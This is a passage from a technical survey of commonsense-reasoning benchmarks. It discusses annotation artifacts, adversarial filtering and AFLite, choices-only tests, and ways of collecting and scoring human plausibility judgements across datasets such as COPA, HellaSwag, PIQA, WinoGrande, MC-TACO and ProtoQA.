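Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, found a large artifact in the story endings. They trained a simple classifier on 3,366 endings without the stories. It used the length of the ending and short sequences of words and characters, with most content words replaced by labels such as "noun" or "verb". Given both endings to a story, it picked the right one 72.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural language model given the stories as well was right 67.7% of the time.

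The differences in style were small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings had more pronouns and exclamation marks, and wrong ones had more negative words such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues point out that deceptive texts share some of these traits. People seem to write differently when they are trying to be wrong, even if they have just written the right answer.

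### Balancing the words in COPA

Crowd workers are not the only ones who leave artifacts, as the researcher-written COPA shows. For the less plausible alternative, as Roemmele and Gordon describe, the author of an item writes an event with no clear causal relation to the premise. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) looked for words that occur more often in one kind of alternative than in the other. Let $\alpha_k$ be the number of items in which word $k$ appears in exactly one of the two alternatives, and $c_k$ the number of those in which that alternative is correct. The word's "productivity" is

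$$\pi_k = \frac{c_k}{\alpha_k}$$

and a word that reveals nothing has a productivity of 0.5. In COPA's 500 training items, "a" appeared in only one alternative 106 times, with a productivity of 0.575. The figure was 0.618 for "was" and 0.388 for "the". RoBERTa, a language model of 2019, reached 59.6% when it saw only the alternatives.

Balanced COPA fixes this by adding a second premise for every training item, chosen so that the wrong alternative becomes the right one. For example, the original premise "The stain came out of the shirt" has the cause "I bleached the shirt" and the distractor "I patched the shirt". The new premise is "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", which makes "I patched the shirt" the correct answer. As with WinoGrande's twins, a model now gains nothing by choosing the same alternative regardless of the premise. Five fluent English speakers wrote the 500 new premises.

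Models were then trained on either the original or the balanced items, and both versions were tested on COPA's original test set. RoBERTa had solved 190 of the test items in all three runs without the premise. These were classed as "easy" and the other 310 as "hard".

| Model | Training items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8% | 72.8% |
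| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% |

With equal amounts of training data, balancing the training items barely changed scores on hard items but lowered scores on easy ones. So the models had been using word cues to get some of the easy items right. But the cues explain only a small part of their success, since BERT's overall accuracy was 76.5% after the original training and 74.5% after training on all the balanced items.

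Balancing also made some items harder to read. By majority vote, crowd workers correctly answered all 100 items in a sample of the originals and 97% of a balanced sample. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.97 to 0.80. In one original item, the premise is "I received a package in the mail" and the correct result is that the package triggered the speaker's curiosity. In the mirrored version, the speaker received "someone's package", and the correct result is taking it to the post office. A person who misses that one word will get the item wrong for a reason that has little to do with common sense.

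### Distractors written by people

Mirroring finished items is slow, so the larger benchmarks tried to prevent artifacts while workers were writing. CommonsenseQA workers wrote questions in sets of three that shared three answer options, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". Each option was the correct answer to one question and a distractor in the other two. The worker then added two more distractors to each question, one picked from ConceptNet, such as "pebble", and one invented, such as "mountain". These added distractors are never correct within the set, so only three of the five options are balanced.

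Talmor and colleagues measured how much the distractors matter by replacing all four with random concepts from ConceptNet. BERT's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. The questions and correct answers were the same, so the 36-point gain came from the change in distractors.

In a sample of 100 questions sorted by type, BERT's accuracy was lowest, at 23.8%, on those where the answer had to meet several conditions and a distractor met only one. One such question is what you can do on a hot day to enjoy something cool and sweet. "Fresh cake" is a good distractor because it is tempting, being sweet, but the stem still rules it out, since cake is not cool.

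BERT also did badly, at 35.4%, on questions where the key was more specific than a distractor. In one such question, about where you may be if you're buying pork chops at a corner shop, the key is "iowa" and "town" counts as wrong. Closely related concepts make difficult distractors partly because some of them, like "town" here, are also correct answers.

Sap and colleagues designed Social IQa to avoid the change of style seen in Story Cloze. They collected some distractors by asking other workers for right answers to a different question about the same event, so those workers were not trying to write wrong answers. For example, one question asks what Alex will want to do next after spilling food all over the floor. A right answer is "mop up", and a distractor is "get ready to eat", which is a right answer to the question of what Alex needed to do before the spill.

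The original writers also supplied two deliberately wrong answers. Sap and colleagues scored all the answers with a word list that rates how pleasant, intense and dominant words are. The switched answers differed from the right ones by at most a tenth of a standard deviation on each scale, while the deliberately wrong answers differed much more in pleasantness and dominance. For each finished item, Sap and colleagues chose two distractors from the four wrong answers of both kinds, keeping those that the right answer least implied.

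A switched answer can keep the grammar of the question it was written for. One item asks what Kai will want to do next after buying something online. The options are to wait for the package, to wait for the computer, and "wanted to save money on shipping", which reads like an answer to why Kai bought it online. A switched answer can also happen to be reasonable for the new question. This is hard to prevent, since people write it as a sensible thing for someone in that situation to do, feel or want.

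PIQA's writers make each wrong solution by editing their own correct one until it no longer works. Bisk and colleagues report that in about 60% of items the two solutions differ by only one or two words. For example, the filling of a hard-shelled taco goes "into" the shell in the right solution and "onto" it in the wrong one. The words that both solutions share can't reveal which one is right. Across the dataset, right and wrong solutions have the same average length, 21.3 words, and at least 85% of the vocabulary in each word class occurs in both.

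Even a small edit can give away the right answer. In one PIQA item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the two solutions are to blow into a trash bag or a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. You can reject the tin can without knowing the goal. People also overlook small edits easily, so PIQA's checkers had a button that highlighted the difference, which made them faster and more accurate. Small edits don't make items especially hard for models either, since RoBERTa did slightly worse on pairs that differed more.

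### Machine-written endings and adversarial filtering

Another way to avoid the habits of human writers is to let a language model write the distractors. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, the predecessor of HellaSwag, started from pairs of consecutive video captions. The stem is the first caption and the subject of the second, and the key is the rest of the second caption. For each stem, a small language model wrote 1,023 other endings. A procedure called adversarial filtering then selected the ones that were hardest to tell from real captions:

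1. Assign nine of the machine-written endings to each stem as provisional distractors.
2. Split the items at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
3. Train a filter model on the training part to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the test part, find the distractors that the filter scores below the real ending. For each stem, replace two of these with unused endings that score higher.
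5. Return to step 2 with a new random split, and stop when the filter's accuracy no longer falls.

The filter combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, how predictable its words were and which common words it contained. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance.

Afterwards, workers saw six endings, including the real one. They labelled each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best. They called a third of the machine-written endings "likely", and such an ending could stay in the test as a distractor as long as the worker didn't rank it first. In one item, a woman sits down at a piano on stage. The correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, but one of the distractors, that she "smiles with someone as the music plays", could easily happen too. For about 112,000 of the 113,000 items,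 only one worker made these judgements.

People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models at the time scored below 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%. When Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag, they found that BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. It scored 86.7% on the full items, 74.8% when given only the endings, and 60.4% when the words in each of those endings were also shuffled.

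A stronger filter alone did not solve the problem. When HellaSwag repeated the filtering with BERT as the filter, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings generated the way SWAG's were. With endings written by GPT, a better language model, it fell below 30%. Filtering can only select from the endings it is given, so if they all have the flaws of a weak language model, the ones that remain will too.

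HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It also added longer passages from WikiHow. After filtering, BERT recognised the real ending 35% of the time when endings were one sentence long, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. In a longer ending, GPT has more chances to make a mistake that BERT can detect. These mistakes also help people find the real ending, so Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, where people were right 93.5% of the time.

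### Deleting whole items with AFLite

Adversarial filtering needs spare distractors to swap in. WinoGrande has none, because both options have to be people or things in the sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues instead deleted the items that simple classifiers could solve. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 items, set those aside for good, and used the trained model to convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their algorithm, AFLite, then works on the embeddings:

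1. Draw 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier to predict the answer key from the embedding. Use it to predict the keys of all the other items.
2. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. Give each item $e$ a score, counting only the rounds in which it was not used for training:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } e}{\text{all predictions for } e}$$

4. Among the items that score at least 0.75, delete the 500 with the highest scores.
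5. Start again with the remaining items. Stop when there are fewer than 500 to delete, or when no more than 10,000 items remain.

A linear classifier can only add up the numbers in the embedding with fixed weights, so the assumption is that an item it solves reliably can't need much reasoning. Unlike a list of suspicious words, this method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the artifact is.

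Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the distribution of embeddings for items whose first option was correct with that for items whose second option was correct, using a measure that is zero when the two distributions are identical. AFLite reduced the difference from 2.53 to 0.12, while deleting items at random reduced it only to 2.51 and a filter based on word counts only to 2.42. When RoBERTa was given only the words near the blank, it scored 50% on the filtered test items, no better than guessing, so simple word associations no longer helped.

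### What filtering costs

How hard a filtered benchmark is for a model depends on which model did the filtering. Bisk and colleagues filtered PIQA using AFLite with BERT, and BERT then scored 66.8%, below the smaller GPT at 69.2%. BERT beat GPT on most other benchmarks of the time. It came last on PIQA because it was used as the filter, so the comparison is biased against it.

HellaSwag held up better at first. BERT scored highest, at 47.3%, even though it had been used to filter the items, so they were hard for other models too. But when Zellers and colleagues filtered with a version of BERT a third of the size, the full-size version scored 63% on the resulting items. They estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours on one graphics processor unless algorithms improved. Four years later, GPT-4 came within a point of human accuracy. On WinoGrande, the UNICORN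 system had reached 91.2% by 2022. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* argues that this score reflects little progress in commonsense reasoning.

Filtering also tends to concentrate mistakes. When an item has the wrong key, a good classifier keeps predicting the other option, so the algorithm treats the item as hard and tends to keep it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a filter deletes 80% of the sound items but only 20% of the faulty ones. That leaves 190 sound items and 40 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 17%. The effect on WinoGrande was smaller, since people still agreed with 94% of the keys after filtering. But its workers checked the items before AFLite ran. A project that filters should have people check the items that remain afterward.

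Checking the answers afterwards does not catch every bad question either. Workers checked HellaSwag's answers, but Chizhov and colleagues, using an automated annotator, still found questions with no plausible option.

It is also unclear whether AFLite removes only artifacts. RoBERTa scored at chance on the filtered test when Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on the 9,248 filtered training items, but it scored 74.7% when they trained it on about 10,000 items from the unfiltered set. The model had evidently learned something from the deleted items that helps with the items AFLite kept. The test may still contain some of the artifacts, or AFLite may have also deleted many sound items. Sakaguchi and colleagues call the filtered set "debiased", which fits neither explanation well.

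### What success without the stem means

Researchers usually check a finished benchmark for artifacts with a choices-only test, in which a model sees the options but not the stem. The last column below divides that model's gain over chance by the gain of the model that sees both.

| Benchmark | Model | Chance | Without stem | With stem | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | Style classifier; with stem, plus a language model's scores | 50% | 72.4% | 75.2% | 89% |
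| SWAG | BERT | 25% | 74.8% | 86.7% | 81% |
| Social IQa | BERT | 33.3% | 45.5% | 66.0% | 37% |
| COPA | RoBERTa | 50% | 59.6% | 87.7% | 25% |

The ratio does not measure how much of a model's score comes from using the options alone, because a model that could have guessed an item from the options may still answer it by reading the stem, as BERT's results on Balanced COPA suggest. Small samples can also mislead. On 100 four-option items, random guessing will often score from 16% to 34%, while on 1,000 items the range is about 22% to 28%.

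Researchers disagree about what it means when a model scores well without seeing the premise. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* states the strict view, which is that such a model should do no better than chance, and that any higher score shows the dataset can be solved in a way its makers did not intend.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, argue that this conclusion is premature. They gave four language models only the answer options from HellaSwag and from two tests of science and academic knowledge, ARC and MMLU. The models saw 5 to 25 worked examples in the prompt, whereas earlier choices-only models had trained on thousands of items. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer position. Llama 2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

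To check whether the models had seen the test during training and remembered the answers, the researchers gave them the question with four identical copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the letter of the right answer could do well, and none clearly did. This check would have missed a model that had memorised the answer's text but not its letter.

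Next, the models judged each option alone as true or false, without the question. On ARC and MMLU they did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must have been comparing options. On HellaSwag, Llama also did worse, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better. For those two, each ending probably contained enough clues on its own to show whether it was right. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks where people wrote the right answers and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style is a likely cause.

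In the most interesting experiment, a model first guessed the missing question from the options and then answered its own guess. This worked about as well as choosing an answer directly. Using a random question from the same test instead worked less well in 11 of 12 cases, so the guesses contained useful information. The researchers then read 50 cases from ARC in which Llama had reached the right answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 42% of those 43 guesses meant the same as the original question. None matched it word for word, which is evidence against memorisation.

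A model that can work out the question from its four options, and then answer it, has shown some understanding. But Balepur and colleagues say this can't explain all of the models' success. It accounts for 18 of the 50 cases (36%). They read the models' guessed questions only for ARC, because HellaSwag's long stems made guesses hard to judge. The best evidence that models infer the question therefore comes from science questions, while HellaSwag, the study's commonsense benchmark, shows the strongest signs of a style cue.

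More recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal when the options gave the answer away. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 12 of these models and found that they recall facts, eliminate options and look for patterns among the choices. In one item, a model picked the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen, and changing the options made it fail. However, the written reasoning may leave out what decided the answer.

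A model that rejects PIQA's tin can without seeing the goal has used a fact about tin cans, which is the kind of knowledge PIQA is meant to test. Neither side's account covers this case, because the model didn't rely on an artifact of style or guess the question. The item is flawed because a model can answer it without the goal, but a correct answer is still evidence of common sense.

Several checks can help tell these cases apart. BenchMarker, by Balepur and colleagues, prompts a model to answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. A second model judges whether the guess matches the original, or at least whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the original. If the answer is right but the guess is unrelated, an artifact is more likely. Another check is to reword the options without changing their meaning, which should lower the accuracy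 of a model that relies on stylistic cues but not of one that infers the question.

The most direct check is to keep the options and change the stem so that another option becomes right, as in Balanced COPA. Unlike the choices-only test, this shows whether a model uses the stem when it has one. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) uses a program to extract a set of such questions from existing datasets. Three doctoral students compared 50 of the extracted questions with randomly paired ones, and all three found the extracted questions' distractors significantly more plausible.

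In the second stem, Dana's phone could be fully charged and the street empty. Looking up the address would then be the best answer, and asking a passer-by would be a distractor. A model that picks asking a passer-by both times is not using the stem. The suitcase option is wrong in both versions, so the question writer should remove it.

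## Ways of asking people how plausible an answer is

Only people can settle whether a distractor is worse than the answer key, and their verdict depends on what researchers ask them. For Dana's item, researchers could use a forced choice, showing all the options and asking which is the most plausible. They could instead show "find a café and charge the phone" by itself and ask either whether it is plausible (a binary plausibility judgement) or how plausible it is on a scale from 1 to 5 (a graded plausibility rating). The same person's honest answers to these three questions can produce three different answer keys.

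### One model for the three formats

Suppose that each candidate answer $i$ has a plausibility score $s_i$, and that annotator $j$ perceives it with some error:

$$x_{ij} = s_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The error covers lapses of attention and also differences in experience, such as living in a village with no café. In a forced choice, the annotator picks the candidate with the highest $x_{ij}$. In a binary judgement, the annotator says yes if the candidate reaches a personal threshold $\tau_j$:

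$$x_{ij} \geq \tau_j$$

A five-point rating works the same way with four thresholds, and the rating is one plus the number of thresholds that the candidate reaches.

Suppose asking a passer-by scores 4.2, finding a café 4.0 and unpacking the suitcase 1.3. In a forced choice, an annotator who makes no errors picks asking a passer-by. In a binary judgement, the same annotator, with a threshold of 3, says yes to both asking a passer-by and finding a café. If the annotator's rating thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, they rate both answers 4.

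### What a forced choice hides

Forced choice has the longest history of the three. Gordon and colleagues asked which of COPA's two alternatives "more plausibly" has a causal relation to the premise, and most later benchmarks kept the comparison. The great advantage of forced choice is that annotators don't have to agree on how plausible an answer must be to count as plausible, since a strict annotator is strict about every option and the order of the options stays the same.

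Near-ties are where it fails. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that an annotator prefers candidate 1 to candidate 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 61% of people prefer the passer-by to the café. A majority of three checkers would then choose the café about one time in three, and all three would agree on one of the two answers 29% of the time. Recruiting more checkers shows more reliably which answer is slightly ahead, but it doesn't make the other answer wrong.

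The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so subtracting three points from every candidate wouldn't change the votes. A forced choice therefore can't distinguish an item with two good answers from one with two terrible answers. The annotator has to pick one in either case, and the benchmark records that choice as the correct answer.

One remedy is to write a question that only one of the plausible answers fits. For *Possible Stories*, Ashida and Sugawara (2022) had workers write alternative endings to short stories, so that each story had four possible endings. Other workers then wrote questions that only one of the endings answers. In one story, Cindy fences her vegetable garden against groundhogs. The endings include the groundhogs climbing over the fence, some other animal eating the vegetables, and a good harvest. Only one ending answers the question "What would be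 the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops?"

Ashida and Sugawara also let checkers decline to pick one of the four endings. They could instead choose "no answer", several possible answers, an ill-formed question or "other". Of these options, checkers chose several possible answers most often, at 6.8%, compared with 1.8% each for no answer and ill-formed questions. So some questions had more than one plausible ending, even though the writers had tried to allow only one.

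The same four endings are used for several questions, so the options alone give almost no clues to the answer. A trained model given only the endings scored 29.1%, compared with 25% for chance. But a model given the question and endings without the story scored 86.4%, close to its 88.5% with the story. Asking for the most positive ending turns the item into a comparison of how happy four sentences sound. For Dana, a condition such as "if she has no money with her" would be better, because it rules out the café through a fact about the world.

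### What a yes-or-no question hides

A binary judgement works when a question has several good answers or none, because people judge each candidate separately. However, it doesn't record which of the accepted candidates are more plausible. Someone with a threshold of 3 would say yes to both a candidate that scores 5.0 and one that scores 3.1.

Yes-or-no answers also depend on each person's threshold for saying yes. If five annotators all give the café 4.0, but their thresholds are 3.0, 3.5, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.5, three will say yes and two will say no, even though they agree about the café. This variation is useful when there are many annotators, because the share who say yes reflects how many thresholds the candidate clears and so serves as a rough graded score.

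*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measures how much people differ in strictness. Six annotators judged answers about four subjects in two formats: a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to yes or no, and a true-or-false sentence. The researchers averaged each annotator's labels, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and they call the standard deviation of these averages level noise.

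| Subject | Level noise, four-point scale | Level noise, true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Trip abroad | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Camping | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| Bad weather | 0.162 | 0.051 |
| Dental cleaning | 0.066 | 0.024 |

On the bad-weather questions, an annotator's rate of yes answers typically differed from the group's average by 16 percentage points with the four-point scale, but by only 5 points with true or false. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute the drop to the simpler scale, but the labels may also have contributed. The four options were "bad fit", "not sure", "good fit" and "very good fit", and the researchers counted "not sure" as a no, so an annotator who was often unsure would look strict. The true-or-false sentences had no "not sure" option.

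In the same study, 244 Mechanical Turk workers judged 2,000 short sentences such as "He drinks milk", with five votes for each. The votes were unanimous for 1,249 sentences, four to one for 497 and three to two for 254. The sentences come from a benchmark that shows them in pairs and asks which is more plausible. "He drinks milk", for example, is paired with "He drinks apple". A worker who sees a sentence alone has nothing to compare it with and must judge it against some threshold of plausibility.

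However, thresholds explain only part of the disagreement. Kejriwal and colleagues found that people's average strictness varied modestly, while their verdicts on particular prompts varied considerably more. In the model, the variation in verdicts is part of $\varepsilon_{ij}$, and changing the format won't remove it.

People also tend to answer yes. In *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*, Eichel and Schulte Im Walde found that annotators favour "plausible" over "implausible" and disagree more about implausible events. A bare majority of yes votes is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good, and distractors are harder to confirm than correct answers.

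Models can also pick the better of two answers while often misjudging whether each one is right. *Two is Better than Many?* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2022) trained the language model DeBERTa to label each option right or wrong separately. On PIQA, the solution it scored higher matched the answer key in 86% of items, but it accepted the right solution and rejected the wrong one in only 51%. It accepted both in 26% of items and rejected both in 19%.

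### Ash retakes a test

Social IQa has an item about how Ash feels after retaking a test, with the options "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely):

| Option | Ratings | Mean | Median | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 | 4 | 3 of 5 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 of 5 |

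Counting a 4 or 5 as a yes turns the ratings into binary judgements. A majority then accepts all three options, so there are three good answers where the benchmark allows one. If only a 5 counts as a yes, a majority accepts "relieved" and "proud". If a 4 or 5 counts as a yes but all five people have to agree, only "proud" is a good answer. The number of good answers therefore depends on the cutoff and the level of agreement required, even when the ratings are the same.

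"Proud" has the highest mean rating, so a researcher who needs a single key for this item could choose it. But its lead over "relieved" depends almost entirely on one person's rating of 2, without which "relieved" averages 4.75, and the medians are tied. Five ratings are too few to justify the choice, and ratings like these sometimes favour a different option from the benchmark's key.

### MC-TACO from question to score

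MC-TACO, the test of knowledge about time, is the best-documented case of a commonsense benchmark built on binary judgements. Zhou and colleagues made it in four steps:

1. A worker reads a sentence and writes a question about time, with a correct answer.
2. Two other workers check the question. If both approve it, each adds one right and one wrong answer, which makes three right and two wrong.
3. A program expands the list to as many as 20 candidate answers. It alters numbers and units ("once a week" becomes "twice a month"), has BERT replace words one at a time, and swaps events for similar ones from a pool of 60,000 phrases.
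4. Four workers label each candidate "likely", "unlikely" or "invalid". A candidate stays only if all four say "likely" or all four say "unlikely".

Step 3 would be risky in a forced-choice benchmark, because an altered answer may be just as good as the original. Here it does no harm, because nobody has decided in advance whether the new candidate is right. The program can also produce many candidates that don't come from a person trying to write a wrong answer.

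The unanimity rule is how MC-TACO copes with thresholds. A candidate survives if it lies above everyone's threshold or below everyone's, and the ones in between disappear. If a share $p$ of workers would call a candidate likely, four random workers all give it the same label with probability

$$p^4 + (1-p)^4$$

This is 81% when $p$ is 0.95, 41% when it is 0.8 and 12.5% when it is 0.5. So the rule removes most disputed candidates, but one in eight of the evenly disputed ones passes with an effectively random label. On average, seven candidates per question remain. Because the rule leaves mostly clear cases, a high score on the test doesn't show that a model can recognise a borderline one.

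Zhou and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Exact match is all or nothing for each question. Let $f(a;q)$ be 1 if the label for candidate $a$ of question $q$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $D$ be the set of questions:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\ \prod_{a \in q} f(a;q)$$

A question scores zero on exact match if the model misjudges any of its candidates. A model that is right about 90% of candidates, with independent errors, gets all five candidates of a question right with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, so its exact match would be 59%. The same model would score 73% on questions about whether a state persists, which have about three candidates, and 39% on questions about duration, which have about nine. Exact-match scores for different kinds of question are therefore not comparable unless the questions have similar numbers of candidates.

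In practice, a model's errors are rarely independent. A model that can't accurately estimate how long speeches last will probably mislabel several candidate answers to the same question. For a given number of errors, its exact-match score is higher when the errors fall in fewer questions.

The other measure, F1, gives partial credit. Precision $P$ is the share of the candidates the model calls likely that really are, and recall $R$ is the share of the likely candidates that it finds. For each question,

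$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and the benchmark reports the average over questions. One question asks how long a company chairman spoke. "30 minutes" and "1 hour" are likely, while "9 hours" and "twenty seconds" are unlikely. A model that accepts everything except the twenty seconds has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8, but its exact match is 0.

F1 favours models that say yes too often. Labelling every candidate as likely scores 49.8% on the full test, compared with 36.2% for random guessing. Exact match instead favours labelling everything as unlikely, which scores 17.4%, about twice the score for guessing. The best result Zhou and colleagues report, from RoBERTa in 2019, is 72.3% on F1 and 43.6% on exact match.

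A model that always says "unlikely" scores 17.4% because it gets full credit only where every remaining candidate is unlikely, so about one question in six has no good answer left. Although people had supplied three right answers to each question, the four labellers can't have agreed unanimously on any of the three in those cases. A forced-choice test would have hidden this by making people pick one answer.

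### The five-point scale

Graded ratings keep the cases that MC-TACO throws away. Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, introduced the scale that later work on plausibility has borrowed. An annotator reads a sentence and judges whether a further statement is true, with five possible labels:

| Rating | Label | Sentence | Further statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Very likely | Sam bought a new clock | The clock runs |
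| 4 | Likely | Dave found an axe in his garage | A car is parked in the garage |
| 3 | Plausible | Tom was accidentally shot by his teammate in the army | The teammate dies |
| 2 | Technically possible | Two friends were in a heated game of checkers | A person shoots the checkers |
| 1 | Impossible | The speaker and some friends decided on a swim in the ocean | The ocean is carbonated |

The scale started from four terms that linguists use for degrees of certainty: very likely, likely, possible and impossible. Zhang and colleagues split "possible" in two because it covers both the teammate's death, which could easily happen, and the shooting of the checkers, which nobody would expect. This is the most useful distinction on the scale for a benchmark, since good distractors tend to be technically possible but not plausible.

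A program generated most of the statements, because people can judge a wide range of statements but rarely write odd or middling ones when asked. Three workers rated each statement and the median became its label, at a cost of about two cents. The median suits such a scale better than the mean, which treats the step from "technically possible" to "plausible" as equal to the step from "likely" to "very likely", though the labels don't guarantee that.

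To make sure workers used the labels alike, Zhang and colleagues first had five people rate 100 examples. They picked two unanimously rated examples for each label and admitted workers whose ratings closely matched the unanimous ones. This brings workers' thresholds for the labels closer together, but partly by selecting people who already share them, so the later ratings will show less disagreement than the public's would.

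They also rated the alternatives in COPA's questions about effects, and judged most of them plausible or likely and almost none impossible. In almost every pair, the alternative that COPA counts as correct got the higher rating. So the incorrect alternative in COPA is usually still plausible, and people answering a yes-or-no question about each alternative would have accepted many of the incorrect ones. The forced choice worked there because Gordon and colleagues had written pairs with a clear gap in plausibility.

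Researchers can turn graded ratings into either of the other formats, but they can't recover ratings from a forced choice. *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility* (2019) paired statements about the same sentence and made the one with the higher rating the right answer. To imitate COPA, it left out everything rated below 3. A project that collects ratings can build its forced-choice items afterwards and require, for example, a gap of two points between the right answer and the highest-rated distractor.

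Converting ratings to yes or no discards information about how far apart they are. For *STRIVE* (2026), eight people rated 120 sentences from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), or chose "cannot decide". The four groups of sentences had mean ratings of 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86. A supplementary analysis counted 1 and 2 as plausible and 3 and 4 as implausible. This separates the groups at 1.89 and 2.58, which are only 0.69 apart, but combines the groups at 2.58 and 3.86, which are 1.28 apart.

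Nananukul, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset*, similarly argue that because plausibility is subjective, a dataset needs finer labels than "plausible" and "implausible", and labels from several people for each statement. They used large-scale crowdsourcing to re-annotate the collection that contains "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple". Publishing several labels per statement also lets later users choose their own cut-off between plausible and implausible.

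Five people can vote on a four-option item with five judgements, but need 20 to rate every option. It isn't obvious whether the same people should rate all the options. If they do, a strict rater lowers every option's score equally, which preserves their order, but raters start comparing the options. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which used the same five-point scale, no annotator rated two answers to the same question with the same type of accompanying argument. This keeps each rating independent, but a gap between two options may then reflect differences between their raters. With only five raters per option, as in Ash's item, those differences could easily account for half a point.

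### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Another way to allow for several good answers is to drop the options and ask many people the question. Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) took the idea for *ProtoQA* from the American game show *Family Feud*, in which contestants guess the most common answers in a survey. They asked 100 crowdworkers to name something people usually do before they leave the house for work. Forty-three answers were about showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast. The rest fell into smaller groups, such as locking the door or saying goodbye.

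Two experts sorted the answers to each of 154 questions into clusters. The researchers dropped any question whose eight largest clusters held fewer than 85 of the 100 answers, so the test has no questions on which people's answers vary widely. A model gives a ranked list of answers, and each answer that matches a cluster earns as many points as the cluster has members, but a cluster counts only once. The score is the model's total as a percentage of the highest possible total for that number of answers.

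With two answers allowed, "grab a shower" and "eggs and coffee" earn 43 + 30 = 73 points, the maximum, so the score is 100%. "Grab a shower" and "wash myself" together earn only 43 points, or 59%. A model scores higher when its answers are common and differ in meaning.

It doesn't check how common the model considers each answer to be. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, added that in a dataset called Commonsense Frame Completion. It consists of 101 short descriptions with a piece of information missing, such as the tool someone uses when putting cheese on a pizza, and 100 human answers to each. The model answers the same question many times. A program sorts its answers into the human clusters and compares the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

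$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_g \parallel P_h) = \sum_x P_g(x)\,\log\frac{P_g(x)}{P_h(x)}$$

$P_g(x)$ is the share of human answers in cluster $x$, and $P_h(x)$ is the model's share. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose that 60% of people say that Dana will ask a passer-by, 30% that she will find a café and 10% that she will turn back. A model gives these answers 90%, 6% and 4% of the time. It ranks the answers in the same order as people do, so ProtoQA's rule gives it full marks. The divergence is 0.33, mostly because the model mentions the café a fifth as often as people do.

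Cheng and colleagues used a statistical bound to choose 100 answers per question. If the answers fall into no more than eight clusters, the distribution of 100 sampled answers has at least a 95% chance of being within a divergence of 0.2 from that of the whole population. They paid $0.15 per answer, or $15 per question, whereas writing and checking a WinoGrande question cost about $0.29. Sorting one question's answers by hand can take another ten minutes.

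They also tested how well each scoring rule detects particular faults in a set of answers. When answers were missing, ProtoQA's rule did nearly as well as the new one, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.88 with the scores based on human sorting. When all the answers were present but in the wrong order, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.79. The comparison is biased towards the new rule because the human-based scores were themselves divergences, but it does show that ProtoQA's rule is nearly insensitive to proportions.

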